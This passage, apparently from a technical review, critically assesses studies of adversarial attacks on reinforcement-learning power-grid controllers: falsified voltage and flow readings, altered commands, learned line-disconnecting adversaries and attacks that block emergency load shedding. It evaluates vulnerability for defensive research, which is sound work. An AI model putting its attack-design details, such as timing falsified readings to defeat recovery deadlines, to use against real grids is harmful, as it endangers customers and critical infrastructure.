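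The same arithmetic is inconclusive for PGD, whose 109 violations a day could account for up to 16 of the 19.96 points of lost reward. The depth of the violations is also unknown, so PGD's attack was worse for customers only if its violations were not much shallower than FGSM's. PGD lowered the agent's own $Q$ by twice as much as FGSM but reduced the reward less, which shows that $Q$ is a poor guide to damage once the readings are false.

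#### How large is 0.1?

Chung and Zhang do not state the unit of the 0.1 limit. Per unit is the most natural reading. Their state vector lists bus voltage magnitudes, their equations put the nominal voltage at 1 per unit, PowerGym gives its observations in per unit, and they describe no rescaling. (Had they rescaled PowerGym's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 to run from 0 to 1, the limit would be 0.04 per unit.)

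The limit of 0.1 per unit equals the full width of the permitted voltage band, or sixteen regulator positions, the full range from neutral to one end. Where FGSM raises the reading at one bus and lowers it at a neighbouring bus, both by the full limit, the difference between the readings changes by 0.2. The true difference depends on the power flowing through the line between the buses, so an operator who also measures that flow would have good reason to doubt the readings. Chung and Zhang say they chose the limit to challenge the agent "without causing unrealistic states", but they did not run the falsified readings through a bad-data check.

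They also tested only this one limit, so the results cannot show whether the damage starts at 0.01, which an operator might easily miss, or only near 0.1. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System* (2024) sets the limit differently. Its adversary represents uncertainty in the power that loads and solar panels draw or inject, and the size of the set of false states comes from conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to build a range expected to contain the true value a stated share of the time. A limit set this way reflects ordinary operation, but a deliberate attacker need not stay within it.

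#### What random errors do on the same grid

Chung and Zhang's experiment has no random baseline. The nearest substitute is *A Graph Policy Network Approach for Volt-Var Control in Power Distribution Systems* by Lee, Sarkar and Wang (2021). They trained PPO agents on the same PowerGym grid, then randomly corrupted some of the voltage readings. One test added random noise to imitate meters that sample at slightly different moments. Another set readings to zero to imitate failed communication links.

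They compared an ordinary network, which receives all the readings as one long list, with a graph network, which passes information between buses connected by a line. The figures are the reward each agent lost on the 123-bus grid, as a percentage of its reward with full and accurate readings.

| Voltage readings affected | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, ordinary network | 13% | 30% | 63% |
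| Noise, graph network | 8% | 11% | 13% |
| Readings set to zero, ordinary network | 38% | 111% | 272% |
| Readings set to zero, graph network | 2% | 10% | 12% |

With three quarters of its readings missing, the ordinary network lost proportionally more than Chung and Zhang's agent lost to either attack (228% for FGSM and 181% for PGD). The comparison is rough because the agents differ, Chung and Zhang's grid has 20 additional inverters, and a voltage reading of zero is an error about ten times as large as 0.1 per unit. Still, an ordinary network can do very badly on this grid without being attacked, so a large loss under attack need not mean that the attack was clever.

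Lee and colleagues suggest that the graph network holds up because readings from neighbouring buses fill in missing values and smooth out noisy ones, while the ordinary network may have learned accidental correlations between unconnected buses. They did not try a computed attack on either network. An attacker who can falsify a whole neighbourhood's readings consistently would remove much of this help, so the graph network's advantage might shrink.

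Chung and Zhang's undefended agent was also a weak controller, since it often broke the voltage limit even on clean data. Fan and colleagues rank the 123-bus grid as the least prone to violations of their four grids, although the added solar power probably made it harder to control. The two agents that Chung and Zhang trained under attack scored slightly better than the undefended one even with accurate readings (−6.88 and −6.73 against −7.11). The large increases in violations therefore come from an agent that Chung and Zhang had already improved on, and a better-trained agent of the same kind might have had a smaller increase.

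### An early experiment with query access only

Chen and colleagues ran their voltage experiment in 2021, when, they wrote, few researchers had discussed the threat. They built it on Gym-ANM, using a 6-bus grid with synthetic load and renewable profiles and a 39-bus grid with real-world data. The agents set the active and reactive power of generators, inverters and storage, so the task is partly dispatch. Chen and colleagues mention frequent out-of-limit voltages under attack but give no count, so the reward is the main evidence.

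The attacker's queries took less than half a second per control step. Chen and colleagues gave the attacker one of two aims. In an "action distortion" attack, the attacker looks for readings that make the agent's action differ as much as possible from the one it would take on true readings. This does not target harm directly, since a very different action could be just as good. In a "grid manipulation" attack, the attacker tries to drive a chosen quantity, here the flow on one line, toward a harmful value.

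The table gives the mean reward and standard deviation over 200 test samples for random noise and for action distortion, each with a budget of 5% of the rescaled readings. MPC is a model predictive controller, which uses a model of the grid to plan ahead, carries out the first step and then replans.

| | Accurate readings | Random noise | Action distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bus, MPC | −0.67 ± 0.9 | −0.71 ± 0.9 | −0.73 ± 0.9 |
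| 6-bus, PPO | −0.13 ± 1.2 | −3.11 ± 4.2 | −5.91 ± 5.0 |
| 6-bus, A2C | −0.31 ± 0.6 | −0.76 ± 1.1 | −3.06 ± 1.4 |
| 39-bus, MPC | −1.41 ± 0.7 | −1.55 ± 0.8 | −2.44 ± 0.9 |
| 39-bus, PPO | −2.91 ± 1.1 | −1.72 ± 1.8 | −15.44 ± 12.5 |
| 39-bus, A2C | −1.42 ± 1.0 | −2.22 ± 2.1 | −8.21 ± 6.1 |

The standard deviations under attack are nearly as large as the average losses for PPO on both grids and for A2C on the larger one. We would expect this if many samples went moderately badly and a few went very badly, perhaps because the solver found no solution and the large penalty for that applied. The average does not describe a typical attacked run, but the averages are still far enough apart to show that the attack had a real effect. With 200 independent samples, the standard error of PPO's −15.44 would be about 0.9.

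Random noise improved the PPO agent's reward on the 39-bus grid from −2.91 to −1.72. The difference is about eight standard errors, too large to be chance if the samples were independent. A more likely cause is that the agent had learned poorly. With accurate readings it scored about half as well as A2C and MPC, so noise that changed its usual actions could easily help. The enormous loss under attack on that grid therefore came from an agent that was already the worst of the three.

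The attack budget is also ambiguous. The attack algorithm keeps each reading within a fixed distance of its true value, but elsewhere Chen and colleagues describe the 5% as a combined ($\ell_2$) limit across readings and say that the random noise obeyed the same limit. If the attack used the per-reading limit and the noise used the combined one, the noise was much weaker than the attack, and the comparison exaggerates how much the attacker gained by calculating the changes instead of making them at random.

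In the best-known example of the grid manipulation attack, the PPO agent on the 6-bus grid charged a battery at peak demand and kept a line overloaded for more than 8 of 24 hours. The average over all 200 samples was milder, with the targeted line slightly below its limit under every controller, by 0.03 for both learned agents on the 6-bus grid and by 0.09 for MPC. The standard deviations were between 0.07 and 0.09, so the line probably exceeded its limit in a sizeable minority of runs, including some under MPC. Chen and colleagues give no figures for the same line without an attack.

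### What the model-based controller adds

Under action distortion, the reward of MPC, which plans with an approximate model, fell by 0.06 on the 6-bus grid and by 1.03 on the 39-bus grid. PPO lost 5.78 and 12.53, and A2C lost 2.75 and 6.79. With false readings held to the same stated budget, the learned agents lost many times more reward than MPC on both grids, so their losses were not an unavoidable result of bad data.

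These results do not establish that MPC is robust. On the 39-bus grid its penalty grew by 73%, and the loss was 17 times as large as on the 6-bus grid. Tests on two small grids do not show what would happen on a grid of realistic size. The attack may also work better against neural networks than against planners. It learns which way to push a reading by changing it very slightly and watching the controller's output. A planner's output often does not respond to such a small change, for instance when the best plan already runs a generator at full capacity, so the attacker cannot tell which way to push. A stronger attacker would use the planner's own grid model, much as Haider and colleagues did against conventional frequency and voltage controls.

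MPC also had an advantage that an operator may lack, because its model was a simplified version of the simulated grid. Chen and colleagues give the lack of accurate models as a reason to use learning, but they did not test MPC with wrong line parameters. They also did not test an ordinary droop rule, which needs no model. With a poor enough model, MPC might do worse than a learned agent even on accurate readings, and an operator choosing between the two would want to know how inaccurate the model must be for that to happen.

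Fixed control rules are also vulnerable. *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs* (2022) describes an attack on a grid whose distributed energy resources (DERs, such as solar panels and batteries) follow a set volt-var scheme. The attacker controls some of this equipment and falsifies no readings. It made its own equipment oscillate, which drove the other equipment into the same oscillation and amplified the disturbance. A reinforcement-learning agent acting as the attacker discovered the scheme's step size and used it to do far more damage. In the other experiments in this section, the defender learned and the attacker did not. The defending equipment here was vulnerable because its response was predictable, as it is under many simple rules that engineers value for their transparency.

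### Attacks on commands, and attacks without a damage count

Kumar and Ravikumar (2024), in *Deep RL-based Volt-VAR Control and Attack Resiliency for DER-integrated Distribution Grids*, changed the agent's commands instead of its readings. They trained an A2C agent on the 13-bus test grid, which has one battery, two capacitors and three regulators, and assumed an attacker who has got past the operator's IT security and has full access to the trained network. Over a simulated day, the grid had 472 voltage violations with no trained agent, 11 with one, and 840 when the attacker altered the agent's commands to all the devices.

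They also attacked each type of device separately, which produced 49 violations for the capacitors, 81 for the regulators and 345 for the battery. Compared with the baseline of 11 violations, the separate attacks added a total of 442, while the joint attack added 829. A plausible explanation is that the agent, which still had accurate readings, used the untouched devices to compensate for the corrupted one.

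The battery's large share is surprising because, on a 13-bus grid from PowerGym, Lee and colleagues found that the regulator affected the voltage at every bus, while the battery affected only those nearby. Kumar and Ravikumar's attack formula puts no limit on the size of the altered command, so the attack on the battery may have been larger in effect than the one on the regulators. Their formula also has the attacker maximise the agent's expected reward, the opposite of what an attacker would want, and they do not explain this.

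Their count is not comparable with Chung and Zhang's either. An average of 35 violations an hour on a 13-bus grid is possible only if the count includes each phase of a bus separately. Kumar and Ravikumar warn that the low voltages they observed could lead to voltage collapse, but a quasi-static simulation cannot confirm this.

This experiment provides little evidence on whether learned policies are fragile, because any controller fails if someone else rewrites its commands. An attacker with that access could simply switch the capacitors off. Knowing the network helps the attacker choose the worst commands, but Kumar and Ravikumar did not compare their attack with random commands.

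*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Ziqi Zhang, 2026) tested falsified readings with both kinds of attacker, one with full knowledge of the model and one that can only query it. The first test grid is a 20-kilovolt network with two substations, to which Zhang added storage and capacitor banks. The attacker may change bus voltages, device data, line loading and the power drawn from the main grid, each by up to 0.1. Chung and Zhang used the same number, but it probably means something different here, because a single limit for voltages and percentages of line loading makes sense only if the readings share a common scale. Ziqi Zhang also tested random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 or 1.0, which would be implausibly large for voltages in per unit.

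Zhang measures the effect of these attacks with an uncertainty score, which is higher when several copies of the agent's value network disagree more about the result of an action, and reports no violations caused by the attacks. The score generally rose as the attacker took more optimisation steps, most clearly when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. With query access, it rose in several hours of the day and followed a different pattern. A rising score might help an operator notice an attack, but an attacker who knew about the score could try to keep it low while still misleading the agent. Zhang did not test that case.

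When the score passes a threshold, Zhang's system hands control to a conventional optimiser. In Zhang's tests on unusual load, solar and price conditions, this handover removed most of the excess cost. Falsified readings would pose a further difficulty, because the optimiser calculates its settings from the same reported state as the agent. Unless the operator has another source of measurements, the optimiser would choose settings for the falsified state instead of the real one.

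## Attacks on topology controllers in the Grid2Op simulator

Unlike PowerGym, Grid2Op ends the run when the simulated grid collapses, so researchers who attack topology agents mostly report how long the grid lasted.

### What a topology agent does, and how its run ends

Suppose two generators at a substation each produce 60 MW, and two lines, each with a thermal limit of 70 MW, carry the power to a city. Because the lines have different impedances, one carries 80 MW, which is 14% over its limit, and the other carries 40 MW. A topology agent can split the substation so that each busbar connects one generator to one line. Each line then carries 60 MW, with no change in either generator's output.

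The split also makes the grid more fragile, because losing a line then cuts off a generator and ends the run at once. If the grid were not split, losing one line would push the other to 120 MW, or 171% of its limit, but the agent would have a few minutes to respond. Training without unexpected outages does little to teach an agent this difference.

The rules vary between competitions. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 benchmark in which a line trips after more than three consecutive five-minute steps above its limit, or immediately if it exceeds twice its limit. The run ends early if the simulator finds no solution to the power-flow equations, or if the generators cannot deliver the changes the agent asked for. A "blackout" in Grid2Op therefore means that the run met a stopping condition.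 The simulator does not model how a real grid's voltage and frequency would collapse within seconds, or how many customers would lose power.

Even the small 14-bus test grid has 1.46 × 10¹⁵ possible actions, according to Peter and Korkali (2024) in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Successful agents therefore rely on more than a neural network. According to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), every competition solution since 2019 has used a warning level, below which the agent does nothing. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) reports that successful designs usually shorten the list of actions in advance, then use simulation or search to choose among those left. In the 2020 NeurIPS competition, all of the top ten teams in each track used Grid2Op's built-in simulation to test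 actions before taking them, according to the organisers, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*.

These additions change what a falsified reading can do. If the highest reported line loading is below the warning level, the agent will not act, whatever the other readings are. Simulating an action first protects the agent only if the simulation starts from accurate data. If it starts from the falsified readings, the agent may accept the action the attacker wants.

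Competition winners make good test subjects because the attacker did not build them. Several voltage experiments used agents that performed poorly even on clean data, so it is hard to separate the attack's effect from poor training. The organisers of the 2020 competition ranked agents on 24 hidden week-long scenarios, and attackers can download some of the winning policies. An agent scores −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching an agent that never acts, and 80 for completing the scenario, plus up to 20 for cheaper operation. Some winners prepared for line outages, but none of these competitions tested agents on falsified readings, so a high score is not evidence of robustness to observation attacks.

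### Falsified readings

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization*, constructed false data to minimise an agent's performance on the 14-bus and 118-bus test grids. According to the abstract, which gives no numbers, performance fell significantly, especially when one of several proposed vulnerability indices had abnormal values. Chen and colleagues describe the target as a deep Q-network and note that the threat applies when the attacker can fully exploit the network's weights.

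According to Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Zheng and colleagues capped each change at 10% on the ground that alternating-current state estimation cannot detect changes up to that size. As with the voltage limits, a cap on size cannot guarantee that changes go undetected. Suppose a single line feeds a substation with a 100 MW load. If the attacker raises the load reading by 10% and lowers the flow reading by 10%, two readings that should nearly agree will differ by 20 MW.

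#### An agent that barely survives without an attack

Chen and colleagues also ran their query-based attack on the L2RPN task. Their stated aim was to test whether agents specialised for the competition could survive slightly altered measurements, but they attacked an agent they had trained themselves, a double dueling deep Q-network (D3QN). Its reward reflects the spare capacity on the lines, with a large penalty for cascading failures. The table gives the mean over 200 test samples and the spread, which Chen and colleagues label as the standard deviation.

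| | Accurate readings | Random noise | Action distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 202.38 ± 180.94 | 168.8 ± 366.0 | 42.14 ± 56.27 |
| Steps survived | 17.87 ± 137.7 | 14.41 ± 495.1 | 4.86 ± 13.25 |

Random noise reduced the agent's reward by 17%, and the computed attack reduced it by 79%. The agent earned roughly 9 to 12 points per step in every case, so most of that loss came from shorter survival.

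With accurate readings, the agent kept the grid running for about an hour and a half of simulated time, and the attack reduced this to 24 minutes. Both times are very short compared with a competition scenario, which lasts a week, or 2,016 steps. Chen and colleagues do not report how long the grid would have lasted with no agent, and it might well have lasted longer. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that a ready-made D3QN agent, running on a larger grid without any attack, scored −80.5 on a scale where doing nothing earns 0.

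The reported spreads cannot all be right either. If 200 survival times average 14.41 steps and none is negative, their standard deviation cannot exceed about 204, but the table gives 495.1. The spreads given for steps may be variances, in which case the standard deviations would be about 12 steps with accurate readings, 22 with noise and 4 under attack, all of which are plausible. The attack's effect on survival would then be far too large to be chance, while the effect of random noise would be only about two standard errors.

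Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent was easy to mislead because the $Q$ values of its best actions were nearly equal, so a small change in the readings could alter its choice. This explains why the action changed, but not why the change was harmful. If the true values of the best action and the runner-up are 100 and 99, switching to the runner-up loses only one point. For a switch to shorten survival by almost three quarters, the agent's estimates must have been wrong, or the attack must have made it choose a much lower-ranked action that was far worse in the true state. Near-equal values might also mean that the network had not learned to tell good actions from bad ones, which would fit its short survival on accurate readings.

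#### A stronger agent on the 14-bus grid

Tjhay and colleagues tested a better controller, the "curriculum agent" Grid2Op baseline, in 35 runs of up to 8,064 steps (four weeks). They falsified readings of generation, load and line flow in three ways. The first imitates ordinary faults by randomly distorting a reading or setting it to zero, for half an hour on average. The second estimates gradients from queries and, at every step, makes the agent's preferred action look as bad as possible within a 10% limit. The third uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking agent to choose when and how to interfere.

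The curriculum agent withstood the first two methods. Reward and survival mostly stayed above 90% of their normal levels, except when a new random fault occurred at every step. The gradient attack changed fewer than 2 actions per 1,000 steps, and the new actions resembled the original ones. If the agent acts only above a warning level, as competition agents generally do, an attacker has no action to change at most steps, which may explain the low count. The learned attacker reduced both reward and survival to below 30% and changed 53 actions per 1,000 steps.

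That gap reflects both the learned attacker's ability to wait for the most damaging moment and its ability to replace readings with zero or a very large number, which the gradient attack could not do. Tjhay and colleagues say they designed both deliberate attacks to escape notice by human experts, but a sudden reading of enormous flow on a line would be among the easiest falsifications to spot. They do not report the learned attacker's results with the 10% limit applied to every change, so it is unclear how well a stealthy attacker would do. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied the physical constraints for agents that solve a form of dispatch in *Physics-Constrained Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based SCOPF*.

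### The competition's own opponent

The opponent in the robustness track of the 2020 NeurIPS competition attacked the grid physically, by disconnecting power lines. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) explain its design in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*. The grid was about a third of the 118-bus test system, and the opponent could attack ten lines, all of which also went out of service for maintenance. Once in every 24-hour period, at a random time, it disconnected one of these lines for four hours, during which the agent could not reconnect it.

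The opponent picks line $i$ at time $t$ with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{\rho_{i,t}}{\alpha_i},$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the line's current loading and $\alpha_i$ is its average loading. A line that normally runs at 40% of its limit but is now at 60% has a weight of 1.5, while a line that always runs at 90% has a weight of 1. The opponent thus favours lines that are unusually busy, without attacking the same few lines every day.

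This opponent is milder than a theoretical worst-case attacker. Omnes and colleagues define the optimal opponent as the one that would minimise the agent's total reward, but use a fixed rule instead because they wanted attacks to be spread fairly evenly and hard to predict. The organisers kept this approach in 2021. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) explains that an overly aggressive opponent would make the competition an unrealistic game, and that the most attacked line should be hit at most about four times as often as the least attacked one. The opponent has no access to the agent's policy, so its attacks are more like random outages that favour heavily loaded lines than deliberate sabotage.

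Omnes and colleagues ran the same agents on the NeurIPS scenarios and on those from the earlier 2020 WCCI competition, which had no opponent.

| Agent | Built for | Score without opponent (WCCI) | Score with opponent (NeurIPS) | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet (Baidu) | NeurIPS | 71.21 | 61.05 | 14% |
| binbinchen | NeurIPS | 63.97 | 52.42 | 18% |
| lujixiang | NeurIPS | 73.73 | 45.00 | 39% |
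| zenghsh3 | WCCI | 58.21 | 19.10 | 67% |
| Only reconnects lines | Baseline | 25.75 | 10.76 | 58% |

The agent built for WCCI lost two thirds of its score when the opponent was added, while Baidu's winning agent lost about a seventh. Preparing for outages probably explains part of this difference, although Omnes and colleagues caution that they had only one strong WCCI agent to compare. Baidu's agent could usually keep this grid running for a week despite one unexpected outage a day, which is the more useful finding for judging later attacks.

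Omnes and colleagues also measured how well prepared the agents were before an outage. At each step they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and recorded whether any other line would overload. They combined the ten results in a weighted sum, with 95% of the weight on the worst fifth of the lines. Baidu's agent was the best prepared at all times. The second-placed agent had a competition score nearly five times as high as the baseline that only reconnects lines. However, it was barely better prepared than that baseline, except sometimes at night. It seems to have earned its score mainly by responding well after an outage, which this test does not measure.

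### A learned adversary against competition winners

Pan and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with an agent trained to cause blackouts. The adversary sees the same kind of state information as the controller, chooses which line to disconnect, and receives the negative of the controller's reward. It trains with PPO while the controller's weights stay frozen. Pan and colleagues call this a white-box attack because the attacker has the controller's parameters, but training needs only a running copy of the controller, not its gradients.

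The adversary could attack at most once every 50 steps (a little over four hours) and could target only about a sixth of the lines. It could not target lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. The controllers were the KAIST agent, which won the WCCI competition, and the PARL agent, which won the NeurIPS competition. The "118-bus" case is a subset with 36 substations and 59 lines. The table shows the mean number of steps before a blackout over ten scenarios of at most 864 steps (three days), with standard errors across three trials.

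| | KAIST, 14-bus | KAIST, 118-bus | PARL, 118-bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 813 ± 25 | 738 ± 26 | 864 ± 0 |
| Random line | 343 ± 19 | 55 ± 8 | 104 ± 4 |
| Load-weighted random line | 322 ± 39 | 44 ± 4 | 155 ± 11 |
| Learned adversary | 160 ± 4 | 35 ± 6 | 7 ± 1 |

On the 118-bus case, the KAIST agent's score fell from 41.2 without an attack to −67.6 under random outages and −80.8 under the learned adversary. The PARL agent's reward, which Pan and colleagues did not rescale, fell from about 773,000 to 95,000 under random outages and 6,000 under the adversary. The adversary usually needed only one attack, so the minimum interval between attacks rarely mattered. In one example on the 14-bus grid, disconnecting a single line overloaded three others, whereas a random outage typically overloaded none.

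How much training the adversary helped depends on the controller. For KAIST on the 118-bus case, random outages alone caused 97% of the lost steps, and the learned adversary removed only another 20 steps, or 100 minutes. When Pan and colleagues measured the same undefended agent again in their tests of defences, the learned adversary did no better than load-weighted guessing (the agent survived 46 steps against 44). The evidence of a targeted attack is much clearer for PARL, which survived almost nine hours under random outages but only 35 minutes under the learned adversary. On the 14-bus grid, survival time under the learned adversary was also half that under random outages.

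Load-weighted outages hurt PARL less than uniformly random ones, possibly because PARL came from a competition with a load-weighted opponent and had learned to protect heavily loaded lines. If so, it learned to handle that opponent better than outages in general, which a learned adversary could exploit.

Pan and colleagues also found that an adversary trained against one agent could harm others, which suggests that some lines are dangerous because of the grid itself rather than the agent controlling it.

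### Is the agent weak, or is the grid impossible to save?

When a controller fails after one outage, it may have responded badly, or no response may have been able to prevent the failure. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss causes an immediate blackout from their list of targets, but the list would still have included any line whose loss makes a blackout unavoidable half an hour later. They did not test a do-nothing or rule-based controller under the same attacks, so readers cannot tell from the table which explanation is correct.

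Other evidence shows that weaknesses in the agents cause at least some of the failures. When Pan and colleagues trained the KAIST agent further against their adversary, its survival under that attack rose from 46 to 333 steps on the same grid, which means that many of the outages that had ended its runs were survivable. It still failed well before the end, perhaps because some attacks were impossible to withstand or because the training was insufficient.

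PARL's result under random outages looks odd beside Omnes and colleagues' scores. In their results, the winner of the NeurIPS robustness track, apparently the same agent, scored 61 over week-long scenarios with a load-weighted opponent. In Pan and colleagues' test, PARL lasted 155 steps, or about 13 hours, against a similar opponent. The main known difference is that Pan and colleagues' opponent could attack nearly six times a day instead of once. They do not say how long each line stayed out, but if they kept the competition's four hours, the grid would have been missing a line almost continuously. The choice of lines or scenarios might also differ. Survival time is a poor measure of an agent's fragility unless the attack schedule is also reported.

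Most of the learned adversary's runs ended after the loss of one line, so it also matters whether the grid met the N-1 rule (security against any single failure) when the run began. If it did not, a human dispatcher would have started from a weak position as well. If it did, the controller either moved the grid into a less secure configuration or failed to respond to an outage that operators plan for. PARL lasted 35 minutes under the learned adversary, which left little time to change the grid's configuration, so the starting configuration or the controller's response is the more likely cause of that failure.

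This would be fairly easy to check in a simulator. An experimenter could save the state after each disconnection and search for any sequence of allowed actions that keeps the grid running. If the search finds one, the agent missed it. A failed search would be weaker evidence, because there are too many sequences to try them all.

### Tests since 2024

Peter and Korkali trained a PPO agent with a graph neural network on the 14-bus grid. To make conditions harsh, they raised demand by 25%, added an opponent that attacks heavily loaded lines at every step, and disconnected one to five lines at the start, trying every combination. The agent uses one policy for normal conditions and another when a line's loading passes a threshold. The figures below are average survival, on a scale that appears to run to 100.

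| Lines lost at the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the agent | 95.10 | 98.97 | 99.05 | 99.13 | 99.11 |
| Without an agent | 70.20 | 37.45 | 15.28 | 4.56 | 0.93 |

The gap is huge, but the top row is puzzling. The agent did slightly better on a grid missing five of its 20 lines than on one missing a single line, though the first should be harder to run. Peter and Korkali present this as consistency. It might instead mean that the opponent had fewer lines left to attack, or that the agent's reconnections mattered more than its other decisions. As written, their rule for the opponent disconnects every line in the grid when none is heavily loaded. No controller could survive that, so the simulated opponent was presumably milder. The test compared the agent only with having no agent, so it is unclear whether a simple rule would have done as well.

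The more informative recent test is the 2026 AI4RealNet competition, which used the full 118-bus network with 186 lines and 62 generators. Its opponent divides the grid into three regions, with 22 attackable lines in total. Attacks in each region come about 32 hours apart and cause outages that last two hours on average. The most heavily loaded line is four times as likely to be attacked as the least loaded. Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered a controller without a learned decision rule. It generates candidate topology and dispatch actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and chooses the one with the lowest combined penalty for congestion, curtailment and changed generation.

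Their controller completed 189 of the 208 week-long scenarios in the final test. On 764 local scenarios, they compared it with simpler controllers and with versions that lacked one component.

| Controller | Scenarios completed (of 764) | Attacks that took place |
|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 | 62 |
| Without deliberately opening lines | 679 | 2,378 |
| Does nothing | 152 | 1,226 |
| Only reconnects lines | 92 | 3,513 |

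The full controller was attacked so rarely because of a flaw in the benchmark. The opponent cancels an attack if any attackable line in that region is already out of service, so the controller keeps one carefully chosen line per region disconnected and is almost never attacked. Krame Kadurha and colleagues explain this and warn that the result measures exposure to attacks, not the ability to withstand them. The rule also penalises the sensible practice of reconnecting lines. A controller that only reconnects lines can be attacked again after each reconnection, and it does worse than one that does nothing.

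The version that does not open lines deliberately is a better guide to resilience, and it still completed 89% of the scenarios. But it faced only about three attacks a week, roughly one per region, when the schedule suggests about fifteen. It also keeps a rule against reconnecting the last missing line in a region, which probably protected each region from further attacks after the first. Some of its success therefore comes from the benchmark too. Still, the result shows that this larger grid can usually survive an occasional unexpected outage if the controller chooses well, so it is less convincing to excuse failures under random outages in general by saying that the grid could not have been saved.

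Learning contributed little to this controller. In earlier versions, Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried a network that proposes actions, which brought no detectable improvement; a value function that ranks them, which at best matched the hand-designed ranking; and a policy that chooses actions directly, which did worse after training than before. They limit this conclusion to the models and data they tried. The controller also has time to search, since 99% of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds and it has to make one only every five minutes. The argument that only a trained network can respond quickly enough is therefore weak for this task, at least on a grid of this size.

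Neither the 2026 opponent nor the controller has faced the kind of adversary that Pan and colleagues trained. Every region would already be missing a line, so the deliberate gaps that fooled the competition's opponent would be a weakness against an attacker who could choose any line. Krame Kadurha and colleagues suggest testing against attackers who adapt their timing and targets.

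## Dynamic simulations: frequency control and emergency load shedding

The simulators in the voltage and topology experiments calculate where the grid settles. A dynamic simulator follows the grid while it is still moving, by solving differential equations in steps that range from milliseconds to about a tenth of a second. For frequency, the central equation in each control area is

$$M\,\frac{d\Delta f}{dt} = \Delta P_m - \Delta P_L - \Delta P_{tie} - D\,\Delta f.$$

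Here $\Delta f$ is the deviation from nominal frequency, $\Delta P_m$ the change in turbine power, $\Delta P_L$ the change in demand, and $\Delta P_{tie}$ the change in power sent to neighbouring areas. $M$ measures the inertia of the spinning machines, and $D$ measures how much demand falls when frequency falls.

If demand in an isolated area suddenly rises by a tenth of the area's capacity, and $M$ is 10 seconds, frequency starts to fall by 1% of its nominal value per second, or 0.6 Hz per second on a 60 Hz grid. In the model that Haider and colleagues use, protective relays start disconnecting generators or customers once the deviation exceeds 0.5 Hz. If the turbines did not respond, the relays would act after about 0.8 seconds. Governors counter the fall by opening a turbine's valves when it slows, and a one-second difference in when the controls act can determine whether customers lose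 power.

An attack can also amplify an oscillation. On large grids, groups of generators swing against one another between 0.1 and 0.8 times a second, and Haider and colleagues cite events in Québec and Brazil in which such swings grew and caused blackouts. Suppose a swing repeats every two seconds and shrinks by a tenth each cycle. If false readings make a controller push the generators in time with the swing, adding 0.05 Hz per cycle, the swing reaches 0.33 Hz after ten cycles and keeps growing toward 0.5 Hz. The same pushes at random moments would largely cancel out.

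Vu and colleagues simulate a short circuit that clears itself after 0.15 seconds. The standard they use requires voltage to return to at least 0.8 p.u. within 0.33 seconds of clearing, 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. A false reading that stopped a load-shedding agent from acting for the first second after clearing would last past the first two deadlines and leave half a second before the third. The same false reading a minute earlier would have no effect, because the agent would have no reason to shed load then. Learned controllers can miss these deadlines even without an attacker. In one of Vu and colleagues' tests, an agent without their safety method left three of the four monitored buses below 0.9 p.u. at the 0.5-second deadline.

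### An attack that stops the agent from shedding load

Wan, Zeng and Sun present *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* as the first comprehensive study of attacks on learned emergency control. Their agents run in the RLGC simulator on a 39-bus test grid. They observe recent voltages at four buses and the remaining load at three of those buses, where they can also shed load. The deep Q-network (DQN) sheds either 20% of the load at a bus or none, while the agents trained with PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic, which also trains a policy network directly) can shed any amount up to 50%.

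The reward penalizes the agent for low voltage, for the load it sheds, and for trying to shed load that is already gone. It adds a large penalty if a voltage is still below 0.95 p.u. four seconds after the fault clears.

The attacker wants the agent to shed no load, so that the voltage does not recover. Wan and colleagues first define the attacker's target as the action that would damage the grid most, then replace it with the fixed target of no shedding, which avoids solving a hard optimisation problem at every step. They built five of these "recovery-targeted" attacks, three from FGSM and two from JSMA, which changes as few readings as possible. For comparison, they ran the same five methods without the recovery target.

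They scored each attack on four indicators:

- the average reward per episode;
- the bad recovery ratio, which appears to be the share of time that the voltage spends below the required recovery curve;
- the average change to the observations, as a measure of stealth;
- the average time needed to compute a false reading, since an attacker has to keep up with the emergency.

The table shows the white-box results for the SAC agent. Every attack changed the observations by 0.060 on average, and the computing times are presumably in seconds.

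| Attack | Average reward | Bad recovery ratio | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2,301 | 0.007 | – |
| FGSM, no recovery target | −5,778 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| JSMA, no recovery target | −9,538 | 0.009 | 0.075 |
| FGSM, recovery-targeted | −17,202 | 0.269 | 0.001 |
| Repeated FGSM, recovery-targeted | −27,158 | 0.394 | 0.003 |
| Repeated FGSM with momentum, recovery-targeted | −22,988 | 0.369 | 0.003 |
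| JSMA, recovery-targeted | −23,471 | 0.362 | 0.077 |

The attacks without a recovery target made the penalty 2.5 to 4 times as large but hardly affected voltage recovery. With the target, changes of the same size kept the voltage below the required curve for 27% to 39% of the time. The attacker's goal therefore mattered far more than the method. The attacks would be fast enough to compute in a real emergency, since even the slowest method could produce four false readings before the first deadline of 0.33 seconds.

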